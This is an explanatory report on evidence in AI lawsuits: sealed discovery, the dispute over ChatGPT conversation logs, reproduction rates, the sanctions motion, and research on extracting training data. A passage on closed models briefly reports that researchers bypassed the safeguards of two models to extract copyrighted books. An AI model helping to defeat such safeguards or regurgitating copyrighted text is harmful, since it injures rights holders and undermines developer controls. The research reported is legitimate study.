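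### What 20 months with Toyota's code showed

Experts who inspected secret software under guard helped decide a 2013 safety case, *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry had sped down a highway exit in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota denied any defect and argued that many such accidents happened because drivers pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

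Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people suing Toyota, led a team of seven that began reading the company's code in January 2012. Barr (2013) recalls in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that they worked in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety-advocacy firm critical of Toyota, reports that he spent more than 20 months on the review. Guards let no paper in or out and banned belts and watches. Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages.

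Barr testified that one part of the program controlled the throttle and also many of the failsafes meant to catch errors. The court called it "Task X" because its real name was secret. If Task X stopped running, the car could lose throttle control and several failsafes at the same time. Toyota had included a monitor to detect failures, but he said it could not detect when a major task stopped running. His team also tested Camrys and found a link between the defects and loss of throttle control.

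NASA engineers had examined Toyota's software in 2010 for the US road-safety regulator and found no defect that explained the accidents. Toyota cited their study in its defence. Barr said NASA had less time and had not seen all the code. He also testified that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that the 2005 Camry's memory had hardware protection against certain errors. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the company let the inspectors see.

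The jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and awarded $3 million in compensation. The jury also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others, according to Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). The verdict needed only nine jurors' votes. Hours later, before the jury could add punitive damages, Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict, according to Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

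The code alone may not have won the case. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, gave part of the credit to a 150-foot skid mark, which showed that Bookout had been braking. Barr's work supported the claim that a Camry could accelerate by itself, and the skid mark helped show that this one had. Someone suing over a chatbot's reply would also need evidence of the conversation as well as of a general flaw in the model. Inspecting the model would be harder than Barr's job, because programmers write source code for people to read, while a model's weights are numbers produced by training.

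### When the public can see the evidence

A protective order mainly governs what the parties exchange. The public has a right of access to documents they file in court unless a judge seals them. Under the order in the authors' case, marking a document confidential creates no presumption that it should be sealed. Anyone who files a sealed document must also file a public copy with only the protected parts blacked out.

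Judges can decide exhibit by exhibit what to keep secret. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sealed 15 exhibits and a brief about privilege, accepted Meta's redactions to two more exhibits, and refused to seal another four (*Order re Motion to Seal*).

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the same court, ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence. The defendants wanted all the conversations kept secret. The Canadian Press article *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the history of public access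 and the policies favouring disclosure. She called a blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published much of the material.

OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, but another company could still make a better argument. In a California case about Snap, the company behind Snapchat, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) argues that the Act protects messages even when a company can read them for its own business purposes. Courts may have to settle that question for chatbots too, since developers can use conversations to improve their products.

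OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the ongoing police investigation. Corley called its reference to the privacy law vague and noted that, in more than a month, no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it.

The plaintiffs themselves asked for some redactions. Corley agreed to withhold "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She scheduled the rest for release on 8 December.

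### The case for secrecy, and its cost

Users have the strongest claim to privacy because they are not parties to these lawsuits. OpenAI cited the privacy of hundreds of millions of people when it objected, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), to an order to keep chat logs it would otherwise delete. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* points out that users have no chance to defend their information in court. Judge Wang responded to such concerns by saying the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the parties then fought over how much to redact.

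Developers have legitimate trade secrets. A competitor that learned which data sources improved a model could skip expensive experiments. Protective orders let judges require disclosure without giving competitors that advantage. Without these orders, courts would probably refuse more requests as too burdensome. Security can also justify secrecy, since anyone could reuse published weapons advice or a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

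The drawback of a protective order is that a party can prove a fact in court with evidence that almost nobody else can check. In the public copy of the news organisations' sanctions motion, black bars cover much of the testimony they cite to show that OpenAI could search its training data, so journalists can't compare that testimony with the company's earlier statements as a judge can. Barr's testimony in *Bookout* became public, but he doubted that anyone could find his full report outside the court system. Researchers who want to repeat an expert's search of a training set can't get the data from the expert.

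Regulators do not automatically get the evidence either. In October 2026, OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The province is a plaintiff in the California litigation, and under terms like those in the authors' case, its lawyers could read OpenAI's confidential documents there but could not pass them to the commissioner.

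## What do conversation logs prove?

The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits want to know what ChatGPT wrote to one user, and a complete record of her conversations would show this directly. The news publishers suing OpenAI want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces text from their articles in its replies to users, and output logs are the best evidence of that too. The frequency matters to OpenAI's fair-use defence because the court will consider whether ChatGPT's replies replace the originals.

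### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024, the publishers asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI (2025) told District Judge Stein in an appeal that it had not searched for them because it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it would first have to decompress billions of them.

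OpenAI was still deleting conversations that users had erased or had held in its "Temporary Chat" mode. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. She had suggested that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those conversations afterwards, in which case the surviving logs would understate how often this happened.

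OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices, and it proposed a way to test the judge's theory. Under the plan in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Order Re* (2025), OpenAI would draw five million records from everything users had typed and received in one month of spring 2025, and another five million from only the conversations that users had kept. It would then count the prompts in each sample that contained a publisher's name or web address, or the word "paywall".

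This comparison could show whether people delete conversations about newspapers unusually often. It could not measure copying, because it covered only the prompts, not the replies. The first sample also mixed kept conversations with deleted ones, which would make any difference look smaller than it was. OpenAI ran a sampling exercise, but the result is redacted in the public copy of the publishers' later sanctions motion. OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over deletion.

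The publishers and OpenAI also negotiated over how many stored conversations the publishers would get. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, before accepting 20 million in August. The publishers chose the conversations from a list that gave only details such as dates.

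In October the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations, and OpenAI refused. It wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' works. The publishers said OpenAI had broken an agreement, while OpenAI said the two sides had never discussed the point. In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang found it unnecessary to decide who was right and told OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. She cited the music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which Anthropic had produced five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered them.

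Wang refused to reconsider in early December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, calling them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

### What users stood to lose

A conversation can still contain private information after names are removed. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) said its process was not designed to remove medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies that did not identify anyone. It accused the Times of a double standard, because the newspaper had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own logs partly to protect this kind of information. Wang had refused to make the Times produce those logs.

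OpenAI also argued that almost all of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant replies. Wang answered that the other conversations mattered to OpenAI's defence because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. Stein added that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped.

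The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in joint filings, dismissed OpenAI's privacy concern as a pretext. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. But a developer that kept very little data would leave outsiders with less evidence of what its model had done.

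OpenAI's narrower proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it would also have made the evidence harder to check. If the publishers had received only the conversations a search flagged, they could not have looked for copying that the search missed.

### Why logs from before the filter matter

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as recently discovered. The two sides still had to negotiate privacy terms for the handover.

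In a brief against the book authors who are also suing it, OpenAI (2026) explains how the filter works. Checking each reply against the entire training set would be impractical, so OpenAI ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to repeat. It put those passages into a Bloom filter, a compact way of recording what is on a list. The filter turns each passage into a set of positions in a long row of switches and turns those switches on. To check a new passage, a computer works out its positions the same way. If any of those switches is off, the passage is not on the list. If all are on, it probably is, although other passages may have turned on the same switches by coincidence.

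The filter can reliably block only the passages that OpenAI thought to include. Conversations from after it was introduced show only the output it let through, while earlier ones are closer to what the model itself produced. Even the earlier conversations were affected by OpenAI's other precautions, because it also trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and removed repeated passages from the training data.

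If copying had been common before the filter and rare afterwards, the publishers could point to harm in the earlier period and argue that OpenAI knew about the problem. If copying had been rare all along, OpenAI could more credibly describe it as an occasional malfunction. The sample of 20 million conversations is not enough to show which happened. It begins in December 2022, and the publishers say OpenAI had gathered most of the 88 million older conversations by June 2023. The sample therefore probably includes some months without the filter, and a single copying rate for the whole period would hide any change.

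### Twenty-four in 20 million

In September 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) calls the rates found by the publishers' own experts similarly minute. The longest matches were 29 and 43 words.

| Whose expert | Verbatim reproductions per million conversations, as OpenAI reports them |
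|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 |

The publishers' figures are much lower than the one from OpenAI's expert, probably because each publisher's expert searched only for that publisher's own articles. The publishers' rates should therefore be added together, and they total about 1.4 per million, close to the figure from OpenAI's expert. The experts also did not all search the same conversations. The Intercept's expert must have searched more than 20 million, because a rate of 0.02 per million would mean only 0.4 reproductions in a set of that size.

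A count of 24 in a sample also leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. Statisticians often model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the average is known. They can also use it in reverse to find which averages fit a count of 24. The 95% interval for the average runs from 15.4, where a count of 24 or more would have a 2.5% chance, to 35.7, where a count of 24 or fewer would. Dividing by 20 gives a rate of 1.2 per million, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.8.

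Ten billion conversations at that rate would contain about 12,000 reproductions, with an interval of roughly 8,000 to 18,000, and OpenAI has stored tens of billions of conversations. Both sides can use this result. A typical user will almost never receive a verbatim passage from these publishers, which helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is no substitute for a newspaper. But thousands of users may have received one, and a copyright owner can sue without showing that infringement is common. Whether a 29-word passage infringes at all is a separate legal question.

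The publishers also gave up precision by accepting a smaller sample. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would have produced about 144 reproductions, narrowing the interval to about 1.0 to 1.4 per million. The extra data would have mattered more to a small publisher. If The Intercept's rate is 0.02 per million, the chance of finding none of its text is about 67% in a search of 20 million conversations and about 9% in a search of 120 million.

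The public figures do not show more copying in the older conversations. OpenAI says the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged reproductions of news articles across 108 million conversations, made up of the 20 million sample and the 88 million older conversations. Even if all 68 came from the older set, the rate there would be only 0.8 per million. This counts against the view that the filter hid a large problem, but the comparison is rough because the experts may have searched the older conversations less thoroughly. The publishers also say that the older set lacks conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web.

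### What counts as a reproduction?

The number of reproductions depends heavily on how an expert defines one. A search that ignored matches shorter than 50 words would have found none, because the longest match was 43 words. A search for any ten words in a row would find many, but some would be common phrases or quotations that appeared in dozens of newspapers. The expert must also decide whether to count a reply that copies a paragraph but changes two words, or one that repeats an article the user pasted into the conversation.

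The book authors' case shows how much these choices matter. OpenAI says its expert searched the same 20 million conversations for 212 books and found 14 "verbatim or near-verbatim" matches. All but two were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors found 31 in the 108 million conversations. OpenAI points out that this rate, 0.3 per million, is lower than its own expert's 0.7. But the authors' larger sample included the older conversations, and the two sides may not have counted near-matches in the same way, so the lower rate is not a concession by the authors.

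A verbatim search also misses close summaries, which the publishers complain ChatGPT writes of their articles. OpenAI answers that nobody owns facts, and cites Stein's 2025 ruling that works are not "substantially similar" in law when they share only facts and ideas. A close paraphrase might copy more than facts, however. The publishers' expert expected relevant replies in 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or between 200 and 1,200 in the sample. The gap between that estimate and 24 could mean that the expert's estimate was too high, or that "relevant" covered much more than exact copying.

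OpenAI's choice of denominator also affects how rare reproduction appears. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than old news stories, and their conversations count towards the 20 million. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned an article by one of these publishers, and all 24 reproductions came from that group, the rate within the group would be 1.2 per thousand. Counting replies instead gives a lower rate, about 0.25 per million, because the 20 million conversations contain 95 million replies. The most useful rate for judging whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper would be the one among people who were trying to read a newspaper.

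### What the sample may be missing

The statistical interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the sample fairly represents the conversations people had, which the publishers dispute. In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had selected because it had deleted the originals. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put each group at 5% of the sample and the total at over two million, but 731,402 is less than 4% of the 20 million conversations in the sample.

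Replacing the conversations lost to the processing error would skew the sample only if the losses weren't random. The publishers say they weren't, and that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages. These matter because ChatGPT may copy from a page it has just opened as well as from its training data. OpenAI says it limits how many words from any one source can appear in such a reply. The public copy of the motion hides the share of conversations that used web retrieval, so outsiders can't work out how large the shortfall was.

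Deletions could distort the result for the reason Wang gave, that people may be more likely to erase conversations they would rather not have seen. If *r* is the rate of copying in the conversations that survived, *m* is the missing share, and the missing conversations had *k* times the rate, then

overall rate = (1 − *m*)*r* + *mkr*.

Suppose a tenth of the sample is missing and had ten times the rate of copying found in the rest, *r*. The overall rate would then be 0.9*r* + *r*, or 1.9*r*, which would raise the estimate from 1.2 to about 2.3 reproductions per million conversations, or from 12,000 to about 23,000 in ten billion. For the overall rate to reach one in 10,000, the missing tenth would need more than 800 times the rate of the rest. So the replacements could make OpenAI's figure wrong by a factor of two without making copying common.

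This reassurance applies only to conversations that were still on OpenAI's list when the publishers chose their sample. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample leaves out conversations that were temporary, deleted by users, or from business customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan. The publishers also say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from the programming interface, through which other companies use its models. Nobody outside OpenAI has reliable figures for *m* or *k* in these groups. If deleted conversations made up a third of the total and had ten times the rate of the surviving ones, the overall rate would be four times the rate in the sample, and a larger sample of surviving conversations would not reveal this.

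OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion items, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses.

Removing personal details can also make copied news harder to find. News articles are full of people's names, and a search for 30 identical words in a row will miss a passage if one of those words is redacted. Software can allow for such gaps, but the public briefs do not explain whether the experts' programs did. Some copying may therefore have gone uncounted or appeared as shorter fragments.

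### Project Giraffe and the second deposition

The publishers filed their sanctions motion on 9 July 2026. They say OpenAI told them and the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs, when it already had a large searchable collection. The evidence comes from Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal anti-copying effort.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI began this work in May 2022, six months before it released ChatGPT. By June 2023 its staff had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the company later had another 10 million. It also built tools to test these conversations, but redactions cover most of what the motion says about the tests and all of their results.

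The publishers learned much of this from Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI chose to testify about its logs. Monaco had already given the court five sworn statements. In May 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's systems had no "mechanism that could search a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers questioned him in January 2026. Wang faulted his poor preparation and OpenAI's obstructive objections, and ordered a second deposition. According to the publishers, he acknowledged in April that OpenAI could search output logs and had assembled the two collections.

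OpenAI has some defense for its earlier statements, because a company may be able to search 78 million conversations it has already prepared but not tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI told the court in early 2026 that the 78 million were unrepresentative and came from the same body of conversations as the agreed sample. It also said that its internal tests had addressed a somewhat different question from the publishers'. In May 2026 it added that the collection had been available on the publishers' inspection computer since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, since OpenAI had spent months resisting production of the collection.

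Monaco's statement of May 2025 is harder to defend on those grounds, because it also covered conversations that OpenAI had already decompressed. Whether it was false depends on what the Giraffe tools could do at the time, and the public cannot read most of the testimony about them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, accused OpenAI of lying to the court, but no judge has found that it did.

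OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the motion mischaracterises events and treats routine discovery practice as misconduct.

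The publishers also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after Wang's May 2025 order. In its June 2025 proposal for the deletion test, OpenAI referred to data it had set aside to comply with the order. In February 2026, Wang said OpenAI's compliance was still an open issue.

The motion asks Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, which would remove the figure of 24 from its defence. The publishers also want the court to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. If the court agreed, the jury would have to accept the finding, but because it would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, it would not establish how often ChatGPT had copied articles.

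### Where the case stands

No ruling on the July motion had become public by late November 2026. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, mentions none. In March Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

The delay affects the main dispute. On 4 September the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide points without a trial when the important facts are not in genuine dispute. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the publishers asked him to rule against Microsoft over what its chatbot gave users, but did not yet ask for the same ruling against OpenAI. The publishers said that question had to wait for the sanctions decision.

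On 23 October, OpenAI again relied on the 24 reproductions, which the publishers want excluded, to oppose the publishers' motion over training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers filed their own opposition the same day, arguing that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove that their copying did not harm the market for news. Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November, so the figure of 24 remains one side's evidence.

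## What can a model's outputs prove about its training data?

Anyone with an account can prompt a model and look for copied text, without needing a court order. Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data word for word or nearly so. A successful extraction is the strongest evidence a black-box test can provide that a model was trained on a particular text. If extraction fails, researchers can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, but its results are much easier to dispute.

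### Why a long match is strong evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% would produce an exact 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). For a 100-token passage, the figure is about 0.003%. A model that continues a novel accurately for hundreds of words has therefore almost certainly learned those words in training.

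Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, turn this reasoning into a rough limit on the false positive rate. If a tester tries *P* prompts, and *U* different continuations are about equally plausible, then

false positive rate ≲ *P* / *U*.

A long and distinctive passage makes *U* very large. Nobody can count *U* exactly, and real continuations are not equally likely, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude. Researchers usually look for passages of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

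A match of that length rules out chance, but the model may have learned the passage from somewhere other than the work in dispute. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce four small parts of the book, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A claimant should therefore choose passages that few other people have quoted.

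A reply may also copy a page that the chatbot has just opened on the web. In its October 2026 brief, OpenAI accused the news publishers of confusing this retrieval with training, according to PayAuthors. A tester can avoid the problem by switching off web search and recording the settings. The tester must also disregard any words in the reply that were already in the prompt, because a model can repeat text it has just received.

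### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues studied 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded in 2021. They picked half the books at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*.

Researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Because they had the model's weights, they could calculate this directly instead of sending the same prompt thousands of times. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

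To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on books that the models could not have learned. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data for Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of appearing, far below the threshold of one in 1,000.

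Most of the models tested had memorised little of most books, but the largest Llama 3.1 model tested had memorised much of some titles. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages it had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43%. Given only the first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

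The same model could reproduce less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the suit against Meta. Both books are in Books3, a collection Meta used to train the model. So a failed extraction is weak evidence that a developer didn't use a book. Extraction may also fail because the tester supplied too little text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when they supplied 50 tokens at a time, but nearly 80% when they supplied 800.

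Averages hide how much memorisation differs between books. The Llama model had memorised a few books almost completely, but it could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation claims are a poor fit for class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many authors, because the evidence varies so much from book to book.

### Books in closed models

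In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four closed models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

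The researchers then compared the output with the original and counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Researchers bypassed a safeguard to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
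| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

These figures don't rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. Although the researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, which hid some of what it had memorised. In further tests, the researchers got more text out of it by starting again at each chapter.

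As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' stated training cutoffs, and every model failed to continue it. That result is reassuring, but every model also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, and one control book can't establish a low error rate. The case that a model trained on a book therefore rests on the length of the matches, and blocks of several thousand words leave little room for doubt.

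Extracting text from a model proves only that the model was trained on the extracted words, since the rest of the book may have been missing from the training data. It also doesn't show where the developer got the text. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, company documents revealed the source.

### Extraction in court

The New York Times's complaint of December 2023 gave 100 examples in which GPT-4 had continued Times articles largely word for word when given their opening lines. Zhang and colleagues discuss a Times report about a Russian unit that had secretly offered bounties for killing coalition soldiers. ChatGPT had memorised the article, including a 25-word continuation of its opening. They point out that a writer could have continued the opening in countless other ways.

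OpenAI replied in a February 2024 court filing that the results were highly abnormal. It said the Times had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and fed the model parts of the articles it wanted the model to reproduce. It also said that nearly all of the articles were on other public websites. OpenAI called this hacking, but the Times rejected that description and said it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

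In its October 2026 brief, OpenAI said it had trained on data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' own websites. If the blocklist worked, the model may have learned Times articles from copies elsewhere. OpenAI would still have to justify using those copies, but the examples would be weak evidence that it had taken articles from the newspaper's own site.

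A German court has made a finding based on extraction. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. It argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI countered that its models contain learned patterns rather than copies, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

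On 11 November 2025 the court ruled largely for GEMA. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that it treated this storage as copying in its own right. The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence. They held OpenAI responsible for the output because simple prompts were enough to produce it, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

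OpenAI also relied on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining. The court rejected this defence because keeping lyrics in a finished model serves no further mining purpose, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before a higher court in Munich at the end of July 2026.

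GEMA won a second case in the same court on 31 July 2026, against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. GEMA accused Suno of storing hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and using them to produce music that listeners could hardly tell from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno denied copying the songs directly. But it admitted using some of them, including "Forever Young", while developing its model, *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de reports. Without that admission, GEMA would have had to infer from the music that Suno had used those songs in development. This judgment is not final either.

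Other claimants have had less success with outputs. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* offered compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* reports that Getty Images, which sued the image-generation company Stability AI in Britain, apparently could not show that the model had produced nearly identical copies of its pictures. Getty also withdrew its claim over training, so the court did not decide it.

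### Do unrealistic prompts weaken the proof?

Unusual prompting barely weakens proof that a model was trained on a text, provided the prompts don't contain the passage the model outputs and the match is long. Suppose a tester tries 50,000 prompts to get a 50-word passage, and the writer had only two equally plausible choices for each word. There would be 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible passages. The chance of an accidental match would be about one in 20 billion under the formula from Zhang and colleagues. If the tester tried 50,000 prompts for each of 10,000 articles, the chance of even one accidental match would be about one in two million.

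A chance match is much more likely when the passage is short. Under the same assumptions, a 20-word passage has 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, so 50,000 prompts would have roughly a 5% chance of producing a match by accident. The number of failed prompts therefore matters most when the match is short, but claimants may be able to keep that number private, as the studios did in *Disney v. Midjourney*.

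The same prompts are much weaker evidence of harm. If a reader has to make thousands of attempts, or spend about $120 as Ahmed and colleagues did to get *Harry Potter* from Claude, the model is a poor substitute for buying the book. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes a related argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he asked to file in the OpenAI litigation. He argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative, a central question in fair use, by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". The conversation logs are better evidence of those outputs than any prompts a lawyer has written.

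The prompts used to extract a text can also affect who is responsible for the copy. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when a simple request produces the text, and that a user who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it should bear some of the blame. A court that treats the model itself as an unlawful copy, as the Munich court did, may care less about how the claimant got the text out, because the output is then mainly evidence of what the weights contain.

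### How membership inference works

Many texts leave traces in a model that are too faint for extraction. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried to detect such traces using only a model's predictions. Their method relied on the way a model often responds differently to records it was trained on. They tested it on classifiers, models that sort records into categories, which they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon.

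For a language model, the tester first gives the text a score. A simple one is the average log-probability of its tokens:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | all earlier tokens),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the text *x*. A higher score means that the model found the text easier to predict. This could be because the model trained on it, but a press release full of stock phrases is easy to predict anyway. More careful tests subtract the score from a second, similar model that did not train on the text.

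Next, the tester chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. To set the threshold, the tester needs comparison texts that were definitely not in the training data. If 1% of them score above the threshold, the estimated false positive rate is 1%. That estimate holds only if the comparison texts resemble the disputed one in every way that affects the score, apart from whether they were in the training data.

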